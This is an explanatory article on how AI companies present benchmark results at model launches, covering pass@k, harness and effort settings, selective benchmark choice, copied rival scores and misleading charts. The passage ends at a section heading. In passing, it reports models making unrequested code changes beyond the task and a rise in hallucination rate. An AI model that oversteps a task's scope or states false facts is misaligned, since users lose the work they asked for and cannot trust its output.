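# How AI companies report benchmark results and their uncertainty when they release a model

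## What does a company publish when it releases a model?

When an AI company releases a new language model, it publishes a table of test scores in the announcement and a longer technical document. Most of the scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to turn a loose question such as "how good is this model at science?" into a number. The company usually runs the tests itself, so the scores are self-reported. Readers still use them to decide which laboratories are ahead, and often which model to use, as Chan observed in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024).

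### How a task becomes a score

GPQA Diamond is a popular benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models it did not build, describes how one such question is evaluated. The evaluator takes the question and its four possible answers, which never change, and adds a template of instructions. One of OpenAI's templates requires the model to think step by step and finish with a line containing the word "Answer" and a letter. The evaluator also chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. A program sends all this to the model. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with, say, "Answer: C", and a text-matching script extracts the C and checks it against the answer key.

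The pass rate is the share of tasks that the model gets right. A model that answers 190 of the 198 questions correctly has a pass rate of 96.0%, the score OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Coding benchmarks can be graded by running tests. In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a description of a real software fault from a popular Python project, then reads and edits the project's files. The evaluator then runs the project's tests. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the fix counts only if the failing tests now pass and no working test breaks. A human expert or a second language model with a marking scheme may grade work that has no answer key or test suite, such as a research summary. If a model says it has booked a flight, Anthropic advises checking whether the reservation exists in the database.

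Models do not give the same answer every time, so a single trial, meaning one complete attempt at a task, is weak evidence. According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results.

Several trials can also be used to calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds. If a model solves a task 75% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in three independent trials is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The chance that it succeeds all three times is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic recommends reporting the chance of at least one success for tools where one is enough, and the chance of succeeding every time for products that customers expect to work reliably.

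Results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code, show what pass@k can add. OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had the same 55.9% chance of solving every task, four independent attempts would have solved about 96% of them. Sol's failures therefore came mostly from tasks it could hardly ever solve, not from bad luck.

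Majority voting is another way to combine trials, in which the model answers the same question many times and its most frequent answer becomes the final one. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the company's model scored 93.3% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, with "cons@64", meaning consensus among 64 attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) pointed out that the same model scored 77.3% with one attempt per question. Majority voting is a stricter test than pass@64. If 20 of the 64 attempts give the right answer but 30 agree on the same wrong one, the model passes under pass@64 and fails under majority voting.

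A model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools, memory, time limits and retries. The harness can change a model's score substantially, so one model can have several scores on the same benchmark. For example, Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported three results on it from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025: 25.4% for the model alone, 38.6% with tools such as web search, and 44.4% for a version in which several copies worked on each problem.

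Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that low effort is faster and uses fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, which companies charge for). GPT-6 Astra has five levels, from "low" to "max". For GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller sister model, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* advises developers to start at "medium" and go higher only if the gain in quality is worth the time and tokens. A developer who follows that advice may get lower scores than a company that tests the same model at "max".

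### The documents and their readers

Researchers used to establish how good a model was in peer-reviewed papers. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined 139 releases from 2025 and conclude in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that company blog posts and press releases have largely taken over that role. Speed is probably part of the reason. They report that the big AI conferences take five to six months from submission to publication, and Chan was already counting a new model every month or two in 2024.

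The technical document has a separate origin in the "model card", which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. They suggested that developers publish one with every trained model, using a page or two to describe the model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. Google and SpaceXAI still use the name. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards, and these are now much longer than the original proposal. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 is 319 pages.

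A release today usually comes with some mix of the following.

- **The release post** is the public announcement, written for customers, developers and the press. Its numbers travel furthest. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* passed on the scores for a coding test, SWE-Bench Pro: 80.3% for Fable 5, against 69.2% for Anthropic's previous model and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT 5.5.
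- **The system card** covers capability and safety tests at length, for safety researchers and a few persistent outsiders. The commentator behind *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* makes a tradition of reading the card before writing anything else about a new frontier model, and still admits to skipping parts of this one.
- **The methodology page** is for anyone who wants to repeat a test or judge a comparison. It states how many trials went into a score and where the rivals' numbers came from.
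- **Outside endorsements** are quotations from customers with early access and from people who run benchmarks. Companies print them inside the release post, where a prospective buyer will see them.

The leading companies divide the material among documents differently. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a release post, a short safety overview and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which opens with a dated log of changes. In the card, OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for some safety tests and warns readers not to compare its figures with those in earlier cards, because the tests and graders have changed.

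Anthropic's June 2026 post for Claude Fable 5 shows the benchmark table as an image, surrounded by reports from customers. The payments company Stripe reported that the model had reworked a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months. One case is not enough to calculate a success rate. The post links to a system card and a risk report for the full tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, published on September 1, covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

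Google spreads its reporting most widely. The model card in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) has a results table dated August 2026 and a link to a separate methodology page. Google publishes its full safety results in separate reports and summarises them in the model cards, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*. The methodology notes in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) state that Google averaged several trials on the smaller benchmarks. They also state that Deep Think's score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad came from single attempts, while the other results from the same outside leaderboard were the best of 32.

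SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also publishes model cards. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has a section on coding ability, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* includes a warning against high-stakes use without human oversight. The company discloses some defeats. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from the Grok 4.6 launch in August that SpaceXAI had compared models on nine further benchmarks, and that a Grok model beat Claude Fable 5 on three of them.

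Meta's recent reporting, for its Muse Spark model, relies on explicit risk thresholds, scorecards and outside evaluations, according to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*. As of mid-2025, DeepSeek was among the companies that reported the least. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found no reported tests of biological or chemical risk for DeepSeek's R1 model, compared with more than ten for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus.

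### Inside one release post: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, had the following layout on September 5, before some later edits.

OpenAI opens its announcement by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". The first paragraph highlights three scores: 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark; and 100% on ExploitBench, where models turn known software flaws into working attacks. All three are at or near the maximum. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" these benchmarks, meaning that they have almost no room left to register further improvement.

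Sections on computer use, office work, coding, science, cybersecurity and alignment follow, with quotations between them. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs benchmarks, says that Astra beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, which also runs benchmarks, speaks of the end of an era but gives no figure. The other quotations come from customers, including the trading firm Jane Street and the legal software company Harvey. Jane Street's representative praises Astra's results on the firm's internal coding benchmarks but gives no score. Such a remark is evidence that a serious customer tried the model and liked it, but an outsider can't check much beyond that.

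The results come near the end: 40 rows in nine groups. The groups are computer use, professional work, coding, academic, science and health, cybersecurity, alignment, long context and abstract reasoning. Each row has six columns, for Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models from Anthropic, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Six of the rows give the flavour:

| Benchmark | Astra | Best rival shown | What the footnotes add |
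|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% (Fable 5 and 5.1) | Nothing |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 65.7 (Fable 5.1) | Nothing |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 65.0% (Fable 5.1) | Nothing |
| FrontierCode Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% (Fable 5) | Astra had extra instructions on writing clean code |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.4% (Fable 5.1) | The Fable score is really from Mythos; Astra had no six-hour limit |
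| GeneBench Pro | 37.1% | Blank | The Fable models refuse most of the questions |

The table supports weaker claims than the prose above it. A rival has a score in 27 of the 40 rows. Astra leads in 21 of those, ties in one and trails in five. One of the five is the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, where Astra ranks behind all three Claude models even though OpenAI calls it the "most intelligent" model. OpenAI also calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, yet at least one Claude model is ahead in three of the six coding rows. Two of those gaps are under half a point and may mean nothing, but someone who read only the headline would not expect any. This fits Chan's experience with earlier releases that specific claims about benchmark results are almost always correct, while headline claims often mislead.

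In the four rival columns, 89 of the 160 cells contain only a dash. Thirteen rows have no rival score, and the Gemini column has a dash in 32 of the 40 rows. A dash could mean that the rival model refused the questions, that nobody ran the test, or that OpenAI chose not to run it. The footnotes explain six of the 89 dashes, which are there because the two Fable models declined most of the questions in three biology and chemistry benchmarks. Eight rows are also labeled "internal", which means OpenAI wrote the test itself.

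None of the 40 numbers has a margin of error, and they do not all measure the same kind of thing. Many are pass rates, but OSWorld, a test of computer use, gives partial credit. Two rows are composite indices, and five of the six alignment rows are rates of bad behaviour, where lower is better.

Some of the 17 numbered footnotes give references or details of new results on prime numbers. The others change what a number means, sometimes by a lot. For one row, OpenAI tested whether models could exploit 20 software flaws from June to August 2026, which are recent enough that they are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times Sol's 5.5%. In the footnote, OpenAI calls Sol's score an artifact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit and says Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is a little over three times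 that figure, which is still a large improvement. According to another footnote, when Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, the weaker Claude Opus 5 answered instead (a fallback), so part of the score in the Fable column comes from Opus 5.

In an unnumbered note under the tables, OpenAI writes, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Astra has five effort levels, and OpenAI published the best score among them for each benchmark. The best level can differ between benchmarks, and the table doesn't show which level was used or how much the run cost. OpenAI adds that it tested its models in a research environment or through its programming interface, where the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. None of the 40 rows therefore quite describes Astra as a ChatGPT subscriber uses it with the default settings.

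## How do companies choose which benchmarks to show?

Meta released its Muse Spark 1.3 model on September 2, 2026, the day before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The results table in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* has eleven rows, and only five of them use a benchmark that also appears in OpenAI's 40-row table, so readers could compare the two new models on at most five rows. Both companies used Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, but they used different versions. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on version 2.1, which Meta used, and 37.3% on version 4.0, which OpenAI used.

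### What companies highlighted in 2025

Baack and colleagues found a similar lack of overlap across the industry. They studied 11 prominent developers, four of them Chinese (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and seven from the United States and Europe, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They chose the developers using the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where users vote for the better of two answers, and a list of notable models in Stanford University's AI Index. They read the main announcement for each of the developers' 139 releases in 2025 and recorded every benchmark by hand. They skipped model cards and technical papers because they wanted to know how companies advertise a model to the general public.

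In 27 of the 139 releases, the announcement mentioned no benchmarks. The other 112 mentioned 231 different ones, of which 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common was AIME 2025, the school mathematics competition on which xAI tested Grok 3, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

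These figures probably overstate the problem for someone comparing two chatbots, because the dataset also includes models that generate images, audio and video. Mathematics benchmarks, for example, don't apply to a video generator.

The companies also disagree about what a given test measures. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence", and Alibaba has listed it under "text". The reasoning label may be innocent, since writing a program takes reasoning, but a reader who compares two companies' "reasoning" scores may be comparing a programming test with a science test.

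Labels such as "general knowledge" can also mislead, because the benchmarks cover subjects unevenly. Nearly three quarters of the announcements used at least one of the five most popular benchmarks for general knowledge and reasoning. Baack and colleagues sorted the questions in these five by subject and found that 30.4% were about science, which in their count includes mathematics, and 3.1% were about art and design. In Humanity's Last Exam, 41% of the questions are about mathematics alone. A model that improved only at mathematics could therefore score much higher on a test that readers take to measure general knowledge.

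Benchmarks increasingly come from industry. Across all 231 benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked for companies and 39.0% at universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. Among the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers used, industry's share was 64.5%. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models, and OpenAI accounted for ten of these.

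The study covers only one year of announcements, so the apparent trend is uncertain. A company can use its own benchmark as soon as it exists, while a university's benchmark has to become known first. The newest benchmarks in any year's announcements might therefore come disproportionately from companies even if there were no trend. Companies also don't always score highest on their own benchmarks. Meta's September table includes an internal benchmark for following instructions, on which Muse Spark 1.3 scored 57.8, behind GPT-5.6 Sol (60.5) and Claude Opus 5 (59.1).

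None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with bias or safety, which companies mostly covered in their model cards. By September 2026, OpenAI had moved some of this material into its release post, where the Astra table has six alignment rows. But four of them are OpenAI's own tests, and only one has a score for any rival.

The study's main limitation is that the researchers could only see what companies published. They conclude that highlighted benchmarks work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measuring tools. Their data fit that reading, but showing that a company selected favorable results would require knowing which tests it ran and left out. Two smaller weaknesses are that a single author sorted the benchmarks into categories, although the others reviewed the results, and that Bohacek used to work for Google DeepMind, which belongs to one of the companies in the sample.

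### How selection misleads when every number is true

Suppose companies A and B have equally good models and both run the same 20 benchmarks. Each model is equally likely to come out ahead on any benchmark, and the result on one doesn't affect the others. A's model will lead on about ten. If A publishes only eight of those results, then even though every score is correct, readers will see its model win all eight comparisons.

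If A had picked the eight benchmarks before seeing any results, its chance of winning all of them would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. A reader who assumes A did this will reasonably conclude that A's model is better. But if A picks after seeing the results, it only needs to lead on at least eight of the 20 benchmarks. The chance of that is 87%, the same as the chance of getting eight or more heads in 20 coin tosses.

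B can do the same with the benchmarks it leads on. Both companies have at least eight leads whenever A leads on eight to twelve benchmarks, which happens 74% of the time. In those cases, each company could use the same set of results to publish a comparison in which it beats the other on every benchmark shown.

Leaving out rivals has much the same effect. If five equally good models take the 20 benchmarks, each leads on about four. A company that compares its model with only one of the four rivals can expect it to lead on about ten.

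A large gap between models is much harder to hide by choosing which benchmarks to show. If A's model had only a one-in-five chance of leading on each benchmark, A would find eight leads just 3% of the time. Scores on real benchmarks are also correlated. A model that does well on one coding test usually does well on the next, so a clearly weaker model may have almost no leads to pick from. A table full of wins is therefore decent evidence that a model is competitive, but it does little to show that the model is the best.

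Meta left some rival models out of its comparisons in two releases. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meta had not said how Muse Spark 1.1 compared with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On a public leaderboard for one coding benchmark, Muse Spark 1.1 was behind GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Meta's September table for version 1.3 includes two current rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but omits Fable 5, which Anthropic had offered to the public since the summer. Leaving out Fable 5 doesn't always make Meta look better. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, for example, OpenAI's table shows Fable 5 scoring lower than Opus 5, which Meta did include.

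### Checking "best" and "state of the art" against the tables

OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". Its table has six coding rows:

| Coding benchmark | Astra | Best rival shown | Astra's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% (Fable 5.1) | +2.1 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 73.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | +0.3 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% (Fable 5) | −0.4 |
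| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Fable 5) | −0.2 |
| Internal Database Migration Tasks | 63.9% | 57.8% (Fable 5.1) | +6.1 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 68.1 (Opus 5) | −1.1 |

Astra's biggest lead is on a test that OpenAI wrote itself. Two Claude models score higher than Astra on the Coding Agent Index, the only composite in the group.

There is still a reasonable case for OpenAI's claim, because no single rival does better across the group. Astra beats Fable 5.1 in all five rows where both have a score, and it beats Opus 5 in three of five. Against Fable 5, it wins three rows by 4 to 14 points and loses three by less than half a point. It would be fair to call Astra "the strongest all-round coding model in this table", but "best" alone suggests a clear lead, which Astra has in only some kinds of coding.

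The table also has no column for Meta, which had just reported 75.4% on DeepSWE for Muse Spark 1.3, against Astra's 74.1%. OpenAI could hardly have been expected to add a score that was one day old, but a claim to be the best covers every model, including those not in the table. Meta's lead is also uncertain. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reports that the score came from a "max" setting that customers could not use because Meta was holding it back for more safety testing. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026) points out that Meta ran its own model, took its rivals' scores from a public leaderboard and gave no error range. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so the 1.3-point gap is about one and a half tasks, and neither company has a strong claim to first place on this evidence.

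Companies do publish results that make them look worse. OpenAI's table includes Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra is more than six points behind each of the three Claude models. If OpenAI had shown only its wins, it would have cut that row and probably the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index too. So it selected for favorable results only in part, if at all. The sweeping claims in the post's text are a bigger problem than the choice of benchmarks, but a patient reader can use the table to correct them.

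Meta's wording in September was closer to its results. It wrote that Muse Spark 1.3 "performs competitively with frontier models" on several coding tests, and Alexandr Wang, the company's head of AI, called the model "very competitive" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). The table roughly supports these descriptions. The model leads outright in four of the eleven rows, ties in one and trails at least one rival in five. In the remaining row, for the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, it trails Opus 5 if partly finished tasks earn credit and leads if they don't.

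Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published with the model's release on July 24, 2026, describes it as the new state of the art on coding and office-work tests "like Frontier-Bench and GDPval-AA". In the same sentence, Anthropic acknowledges that the model remains behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. Readers can check the claim for the two named tests, but the word "like" implies that it also covers an unknown number of others.

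GDPval-AA is one of many tests that Artificial Analysis runs. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, found it "a bit weird to see Anthropic picking and choosing" among Artificial Analysis's scores, because Opus 5 was not at the top on some of the other tests. It did come first in aggregate. One less flattering result was on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall without sources. *Claude Opus 5 outscores Fable 5 on 8 of 13 benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported that Opus 5 gained 7 points of accuracy on this test, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%. The prose of Anthropic's post doesn't mention AA-Omniscience.

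The count in Buntz's headline, 8 of 13, comes from Anthropic's own comparison of the two models, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) also reported. If two models were equally good and the 13 benchmarks were independent, a given model would win at least eight of them 29% of the time. Anthropic states in the system card that Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Fable 5, and Buntz repeats this below the headline. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) gave the models 61 and 60 points on its index and called them "effectively tied". All of these sources are consistent with the two models having roughly equal ability, but someone who saw only the headline count would probably conclude that Opus 5 is better.

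### Misleading charts

A chart can mislead even when the numbers printed on it are right. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream in August 2025, one bar chart of benchmark results showed the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% at the same height, and the bar for 52.8% taller than both (FlowingData, 2025). The 52.8% was one of GPT-5's scores, and the 69.1% was its predecessor's. Futurism's *Off the Charts* pointed out that the chart made GPT-5's lower score look better.

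A second chart in the livestream dealt with deception. There the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the errors in the GPT-5 launch charts a "mega chart screwup". Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* quotes his explanation that staff got the bars wrong on one slide and the numbers wrong on another. If the deception chart was the slide with wrong numbers, its bars may have been correct. OpenAI apologised and corrected the charts in its blog post, but the video still has the originals, according to Futurism.

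An accident seems the most likely explanation. Someone who wanted to deceive viewers probably wouldn't print the correct number on a bar of the wrong height, where anyone can see the mismatch. But the coding chart did make GPT-5 look better than its scores did, and viewers who glanced at the bars and never saw the correction will have come away with the wrong ranking.

The scale of a chart can cause a milder version of the same problem. On an axis that starts at 60%, the bar for a score of 64% is twice as tall as the bar for 62%. thezvi noticed something similar in an official graph of Claude Opus 5's FrontierCode scores at different levels of reasoning effort. The scores fell at the higher levels, and the scale exaggerated the fall. The model had been making unrequested changes, which the benchmark penalises. According to Buntz, a brief instruction to stay within the task recovered most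 of the loss.

This chart's scale exaggerated a weakness in Anthropic's own model, so Anthropic gained nothing from it. A stretched axis is therefore weak evidence of intent to mislead. Readers can most easily avoid being misled by reading the axis numbers before looking at the shape of the line.

### Why companies change their benchmarks

The most common technical reason for replacing a benchmark is saturation. The six models in OpenAI's table all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a difference of about seven questions out of 198. The same models range from 19.1% to 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a buyer can learn far more from that test about how they differ.

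Benchmarks now saturate quickly. When Opus 5 came out, OSWorld 2.0 was a few weeks old, and scores on it had already reached about 70%. thezvi reported that Kiana Ehsani of Anthropic was offering to sponsor a new computer-use benchmark hard enough that Opus 5 would score below 50%. State-of-the-art claims also go out of date quickly. In July, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had scored three times as high as the next-best model on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. In OpenAI's table six weeks later, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Astra scored 99.9%, although OpenAI had changed two settings in the software that runs the test.

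This turnover helps explain why 71.9% of the benchmarks in the study by Baack and colleagues were less than about three years old. It also explains some of the fragmentation they found, because companies that move to harder tests at different times have fewer tests in common.

Companies also change benchmarks because of contamination, where benchmark material ends up in a model's training data. OpenAI added its test of recent software flaws for this reason.

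Known errors in a benchmark seem to matter less to companies. More than 60% of the 2025 mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after a July review found many faulty answers in it, according to Baack and colleagues. However, the exam was only six months old at the time of the review and was still gaining users.

Companies also want tests that resemble their customers' work. Six of the eleven rows in Meta's table are about agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, and Wang told Axios that the improvements would help with the personal agents that Meta plans to sell. Anthropic's post for Opus 5 features AutomationBench, a test from the software company Zapier of whether models can complete business tasks from start to finish. A company that wants to automate its invoices will learn more from AutomationBench than from a mathematics competition. During 2025, announcements across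 the industry featured tests of agents more often and mathematics and coding less often, and all 12 strategic planning benchmarks in the dataset dated from that year.

A company can also easily bend the argument from relevance, because it decides which customers to have in mind. Anthropic sells Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Fable 5 and often compares scores at a given cost per task. For example, it reports that Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best result on OSWorld 2.0 at just over a third of the cost. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for Astra, twice the price of Opus 5, and its table shows the best score at any effort level, with no column for cost. Both are legitimate ways to compare models, and each suits the company that chose it.

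An outsider usually can't tell whether a company dropped a benchmark because it was saturated or because the new model did badly on it. It would help if companies reported the old test alongside its replacement for a while. OpenAI did this with the ARC-AGI puzzles. Its table includes all three generations of the test, even the first, on which every reported score is at least 97.5%.

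## Are the scores in a comparison table measured the same way?

Often they are not. In most cases, the company releasing a model ran only its own models and copied the other scores from rivals' announcements or public leaderboards. The people who produced those scores may have used different tools, time limits or even questions. The table has one column per model, which makes it look as if every model took the same tests.

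### Where the numbers come from

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* describes a typical approach. For rival models, Google used the scores their developers had reported, taking the one at the highest reasoning setting when it was available. Google tested rival models itself only when it found no published score, for example on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The source of the scores can also change from row to row, as in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Google ran its own models and took rivals' scores from the public leaderboard, using only results from the benchmark's default harness, which should give a fairly even comparison. On SWE-Bench Pro, Google ran Gemini in an internal version of Antigravity, its own coding tool. On Toolathlon, which tests how well models use office and shopping software, the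 benchmark's authors ran Gemini.

Meta's rule for its first Muse Spark model was more generous to rivals. According to its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, Meta compared each rival's published score with its own re-run and reported the better one. The higher of two noisy measurements tends to be slightly too high, so this rule favours the rivals a little. But for coding and agent benchmarks, where the setup matters most, Meta used the published score whenever there was one.

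For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic similarly took scores for rival models generally from the models' makers or from leaderboards, and in some cases ran the tests itself. OpenAI's post for GPT-6 Astra has footnotes on particular rows but no general rule.

An outsider can sometimes work out where a score came from by matching digits. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, noticed that OpenAI's row for Humanity's Last Exam has the same three Claude scores as Anthropic's system card (65.0%, 63.8% and 63.6%). A single row can also combine scores from several sources. In the row for Terminal-Bench 4.0, Marie found four scores from Anthropic's card and Google's 19.1% for Gemini. Another version of OpenAI's table gives Fable 5 the public leaderboard's score of 44.5% instead of Anthropic's 42.0%.

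Copying scores does little harm when the test setups match. For example, Anthropic measured 52.3% for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the public leaderboard lists 51.8%. Marie argues that the problem is unequal treatment. The staff preparing a launch may spend a long time tuning the settings for the new model, but compare it with rivals' scores from an older harness or a lower reasoning effort.

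In one row of its comparison table, OpenAI lists FrontierCode scores of 64.5% for Astra and 63.6% for Fable 5.1, but the two models were not given the same instructions. FrontierCode penalises unrequested changes, and OpenAI gave Astra a message telling it to avoid unrelated cleanup and excessive test files. Anthropic had found that a comparable instruction reduced Fable 5.1's unrequested edits, but it published the score without one to keep to the official test. OpenAI says it did not optimise the message for the test and that Codex, its coding product, uses a similar one. Astra's score may therefore be a good guide to what Codex users get, but its 0.9-point lead could come entirely from the instruction.

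Leaderboard scores can count faults in the test harness as model failures. The Toolathlon leaderboard gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 76.2% from 324 trials, including 11 in which the harness produced no attempt. Without those 11 trials, the score would be about 78.9%, close to the 79.9% that Anthropic measured. If another company copied the leaderboard score into its comparison table and ran its own model without such faults, its model would gain an advantage of almost three points.

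A company can avoid some of these problems by testing its rivals' models itself, as OpenAI did for HealthBench Professional. It used GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models' answers and got 60.9% for Fable 5. Anthropic, which used a Claude model as the grader, got 63.3%. Astra scored 63.4%, so its lead over Fable 5 is 2.5 points with OpenAI's number and 0.1 with Anthropic's. OpenAI's number is probably better for this comparison because OpenAI tried to follow the same procedure for every model. But readers then have to trust a company to test its competitor's models well.

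The choice of grader can change scores far more than it did here. Anthropic's card says DRACO's creators found that a different grader can shift scores on their benchmark of research questions by 10 to 25 points. The models stayed in the same order, so a table that uses one grader throughout could still rank them correctly.

### Four DeepSWE scores in one week

Four companies released models in the first week of September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 first, then Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra last. All four published a score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. The company Datacurve runs the benchmark's public leaderboard.

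The table below shows which company published which score. Google's figures come from a copy of its results published by Vellum, a company that sells an AI assistant.

| Model | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | – | – | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 74.0% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 72.7% | 73.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 73.7% | – | 73.8% |
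| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | – | 75.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 74.1% |

Marie writes that the four new scores are "not four observations from one controlled experiment". Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 five times and published the average. OpenAI published the highest score Astra reached at any reasoning effort. Google and Meta both took their rivals' scores from Datacurve's leaderboard. According to Tenten, Meta's own 75.4% for Muse Spark was not on that leaderboard as of September 4.

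The small disagreements about Opus 5 and Sol probably come from rounding. In June, *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026) showed a copy of the leaderboard with only whole percentages. If Opus 5 scored 73.7%, the leaderboard would show 74%, and someone copying it into a table with one decimal place might write 74.0%. The same rounding would turn Sol's 72.7% into the 73.0% that Meta reports. These differences were enough to change a ranking, since Gemini 3.8 Flash is 0.3 points behind Opus 5 in Google's table and 0.1 points ahead of it in OpenAI's.

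Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says that the model "outperforms most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE. The scores are consistent with this, but the model's lead over Sol is about one task out of 113. Gemini, Astra and Muse Spark are within 1.7 points of one another. The leaderboard's margins of error in June were around four to six points, so these results are too close to rank the three models.

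Fable 5.1's score, which is more than six points (about seven tasks) below Gemini's, is harder to dismiss. Anthropic says that the hidden tests often fit only one reference solution, and that Fable 5.1 failed some because it did more than the task required, such as checking inputs for errors. This may well be true, and such code might suit a customer. But the other models faced the same kind of hidden tests, so this explanation alone doesn't make the scores incomparable.

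OpenAI's table also shows Fable 5.1 scoring 2.5 points below its predecessor, Fable 5, which has 69.9%. Fable 5.1's score is Anthropic's own average, while Fable 5's matches the 70% on the June leaderboard. Because the two scores come from different setups, the gap is weak evidence that the newer model got worse.

In these tables, Muse Spark looks like the best coding model and Fable 5.1 looks far behind, but Fable 5.1 came first in two tests where one organisation ran every model. The software company Cursor tested models on its own coding benchmark, in its own product, and measured 73.4% for Fable 5.1, 70.0% for Opus 5 and 67.2% for Sol. On FrontierSWE v2, Proximal's benchmark of very long engineering tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 0.57 out of 1 and Sol scored 0.32. Anthropic chose to cite both results, and neither includes Astra or Muse Spark, but they make it unlikely that Fable 5.1 is generally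 weak at coding.

### One model with several scores

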